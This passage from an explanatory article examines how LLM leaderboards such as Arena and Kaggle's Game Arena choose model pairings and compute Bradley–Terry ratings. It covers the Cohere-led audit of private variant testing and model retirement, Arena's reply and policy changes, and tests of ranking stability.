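$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}},$$

where n<sub>a</sub> is the number of votes on pair a so far and σ<sub>a</sub><sup>2</sup> is the estimated variance. At equal variance, a pair with 100 votes comes up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. A new model has few votes against anyone, so the rule favours its pairs.

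In tests on votes simulated from fitted Bradley–Terry ratings, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings. A rating draws on all of a model's comparisons, so it depends much less on any one pair.

Later policies were simpler. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, each of the ten highest-rated models a weight of 3, and most others a weight of 1. If the site drew both models in a match independently by weight, a given pair of top-ten models would meet nine times as often as a given pair with a weight of 1.

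By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had replaced these numbers with a "typically uniform" chance of selection for each public model, with adjustments that, for example, showed new and leading models more often. The newest version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps "typically uniform" but drops the examples, so readers can no longer tell which models get extra comparisons. It also requires every battle to include at least one public model and at least 20% of battles to include only public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased model.

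Some battles now begin in the middle of a conversation. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted these votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both biases in the Bradley–Terry fit so that they don't count towards a model's rating.

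### When uneven sampling matters

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, uneven sampling mainly affects precision. For a model compared n times with well-measured opponents of about its own strength, and leaving ties aside, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \pm\frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The interval around a model's Elo rating extends 22 points either way after 1,000 votes, the current minimum for a place on the leaderboard, and 7 points after 10,000. A model that appears a tenth as often as another has an interval about three times as wide. Its position is more likely to be wrong, but about as likely to be too high as too low.

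If the rating model doesn't hold, the schedule can change the ranking. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, X falls behind Y if the two play each other too often. If X and Y were in the top ten and Z was an ordinary model, the May 2025 weights would make X and Y meet three times as often as either meets Z, which is enough to put Y first.

Arena corrects for this with the reweighting described earlier, so it estimates the ratings that equal numbers of votes on every pair would give. Chiang and colleagues note that, if the standard errors are calculated suitably, the confidence intervals for these ratings remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

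This is why Arena says its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is reasonable for the schedule, but the correction can't supply votes on pairs that the site has stopped drawing, or undo a company's choice of which results to publish. It also doesn't settle what a single ranking should mean when preferences conflict. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) saves votes by choosing prompts as well as models, but leaves open how reliably its rankings reflect human judgments in that case.

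### An audit and a reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is a large audit of Arena by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after Cohere staff noticed that Arena was showing one of their models less often than proprietary ones. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

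The audit found that, on their busiest days in early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. These are daily maximums, so they probably overstate the lasting difference. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience.

Arena also objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% for the share of data that went to open models, and gave its own as 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the audit's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

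Private testing was more contentious. The audit found that Meta had 27 unreleased variants on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and that Google had ten. It identified them by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong. A company could test many variants, see all the scores and publish only the best. The audit found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Arena answered that every provider could use it, that the rules had been public since March 2024, and that large labs submit more models because they build more.

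When a company picks the best score from many variants, part of the gain is real if the variants differ in quality, because the company has found its better model, and the rest is luck. The audit's simulation doesn't separate the two, and its text is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the size of the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed.

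Arena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives 14 points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 equally good models will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high. For 27 variants with only 1,000 votes each, the same calculation gives about 22 points.

A 14-point advantage raises an even win rate only to 52%, but it can change a model's rank because neighbours on a leaderboard are often closer than that. The auditors submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, which can put a weaker model above a stronger one even if the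 matchmaking is fair and the rating formula is correct.

The published score may also belong to a different model from the one people can use. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

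The audit's third complaint was that Arena had cut the sampling of 205 of the 243 models to nearly zero, although its official list of retired models named only 47. Retirement matters because the prompts change, and a retired model's old results don't measure how it would do on newer ones. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

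The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, and the battles gradually shift from the first to the second. If D retires halfway through, B keeps its early wins against D and avoids the later losses. The final ranking puts B and C too high, and A and D too low. Reweighting the votes can't fix this, because there are no later votes on D. The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the remaining models, but its win probabilities are invented, so it doesn't show how often this has happened on Arena.

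More battles also give a company more prompts to learn from. The researchers trained versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the live site could be very different. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that frequent sampling helps a company train for the leaderboard.

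### What Arena has changed

Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired. Since September 2025, it has also marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ.

Arena has adopted neither of the audit's main demands, a fixed limit on private variants and publication of every score. Companies may still test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and receive the results privately. Arena may also have become less open about votes. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to release all votes used for the public leaderboard, but it now promises only a fraction of the platform's data.

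The current policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether Arena then drops the older ones. If Arena keeps them and collects an equal number of new votes, about half of the gain from luck remains. Using only new votes would remove that gain. Arena has restricted votes by date before. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

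### Playing the undecided pairs

Kaggle's Game Arena matches models more systematically for its standing leaderboard. For each game, Plomecka and colleagues first set a target number of matches for every pair of models, usually 20 with each model moving first. They reduce the target when the ratings make it clear which model is better.

They measure this confidence as

$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|d|}{s}\right),$$

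where d is the fitted rating gap between the two models, s is its standard error, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A value of 0.5 means that nothing is known about the order. Up to q = 0.95, the target T stays the same. Above that it falls to

$$T\left(1-\big(20\,(q-0.95)\big)^3\right),$$

rounded down. A target of 100 matches becomes 78 at 98% confidence, 48 at 99%, and zero at complete certainty. The system recalculates the targets every few minutes, so a pair can resume playing if new results make its order less certain. In practice, pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their full target, and pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

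The overall ranking combines ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. Poker had 29,932 matches and chess only 8,838, so an unweighted pooled fit would have given poker more than three times as much influence as chess. Plomecka and colleagues give every game the same total weight in a single Bradley–Terry fit. This weighting can affect how models with different strengths rank. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level overall, but Opus did better at most board games and Sol at poker and bargaining.

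The system played 147,015 matches for 39 models, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 it would have played if every scheduled pair had played its full target. This slightly overstates the reduction, because the software counted each match in the two team games as four results and so stopped those games too early. With correct counting, the reduction would be at least 53.3%. In the eight two-player games, which didn't have this error, it was 61.9%.

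Chess is the only game in which Plomecka and colleagues checked the shortened schedule against a full set of real games. They replayed the scheduler on a complete round robin of 6,120 games among 18 models, using 1,462 games. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.978 with the full round robin's ranking. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average fewer than two of the 153 pairs were reversed. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs reversed about three. The scheduler always found the same top five as the full round robin, while the even schedule did so in 54.5% of runs.

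A full round robin contains errors too, so the scheduler was also tested in simulations where each model's true strength was known. With 40 models, it played 75% fewer games than the full round robin and put about 18 of the 780 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 11 for the round robin. For most purposes, the saving in games seems worth the loss of accuracy.

They didn't check the combined ranking of ten games against full play, which would have cost another $2.4 million. One reason for caution is that the fit gives the games equal weight but, unlike Arena, doesn't correct for how often each pair meets within a game, so pairs of similar strength have more influence than they would in a round robin. In the example of X, Y and Z, X and Y are close and would keep playing each other after their games against Z had mostly stopped, which could put Y first. The chess result suggests that such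 cases are rare in chess, but bargaining or word association may be different.

### Does it matter who else takes part?

Even when every pair plays equally often, a model's rating can depend on which other models are in the field. Suppose Y beats X 60% of the time, but X finishes ahead of Y and Z because it does better against Z than Y does. If X's developer entered two more copies of X, Y could move into first place because it would have three opponents that it beats 60% of the time. If win rates followed the Bradley–Terry model, adding copies or new opponents would not change the expected rating gaps.

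Game Arena's growth from 23 to 39 models provides some evidence on this. Fifteen of the original models stayed in the same form. Their rankings relative to each other before and after the expansion had a Kendall correlation of 0.962, meaning that two of the 105 pairs switched order, and no model moved by more than one place. Some of that change may come from additional games rather than the new opponents.

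*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test because every pair of models plays the same number of rounds. One model looks at its opponent's earlier answers, writes a question designed to draw a wrong answer, and supplies the correct one. A panel of AI judges rejects faulty questions and grades the opponent's reply. The two models then swap roles. The largest tournament had 18 models and 12,240 rounds, or 80 for each of the 153 pairs. The ratings came from a Bradley–Terry fit.

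Chen and colleagues then left out all the models from one company at a time. The order of the remaining models hardly changed, and its correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.991 to 0.999. Smaller fields of ten models, chosen to keep a mix of companies, had an average correlation of 0.984. Swapping two neighbours in a field of ten gives a Spearman correlation of 0.988, so the typical change was slightly larger than one such swap. Removing a company also removes its closely related models, the opponents most likely to distort a Bradley–Terry fit.

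The task affected the ranking much more than the set of competing models did. In an earlier LivingArena tournament with ten models, the ranking correlated at only 0.406 with Arena's ranking of the same models. GPT-5.5 came first in LivingArena and fifth in Arena, while Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth in LivingArena and first in Arena. Opus answered 91.3% of valid questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. Arena's voters see only answers, so weakness at writing questions doesn't lower its rank there.
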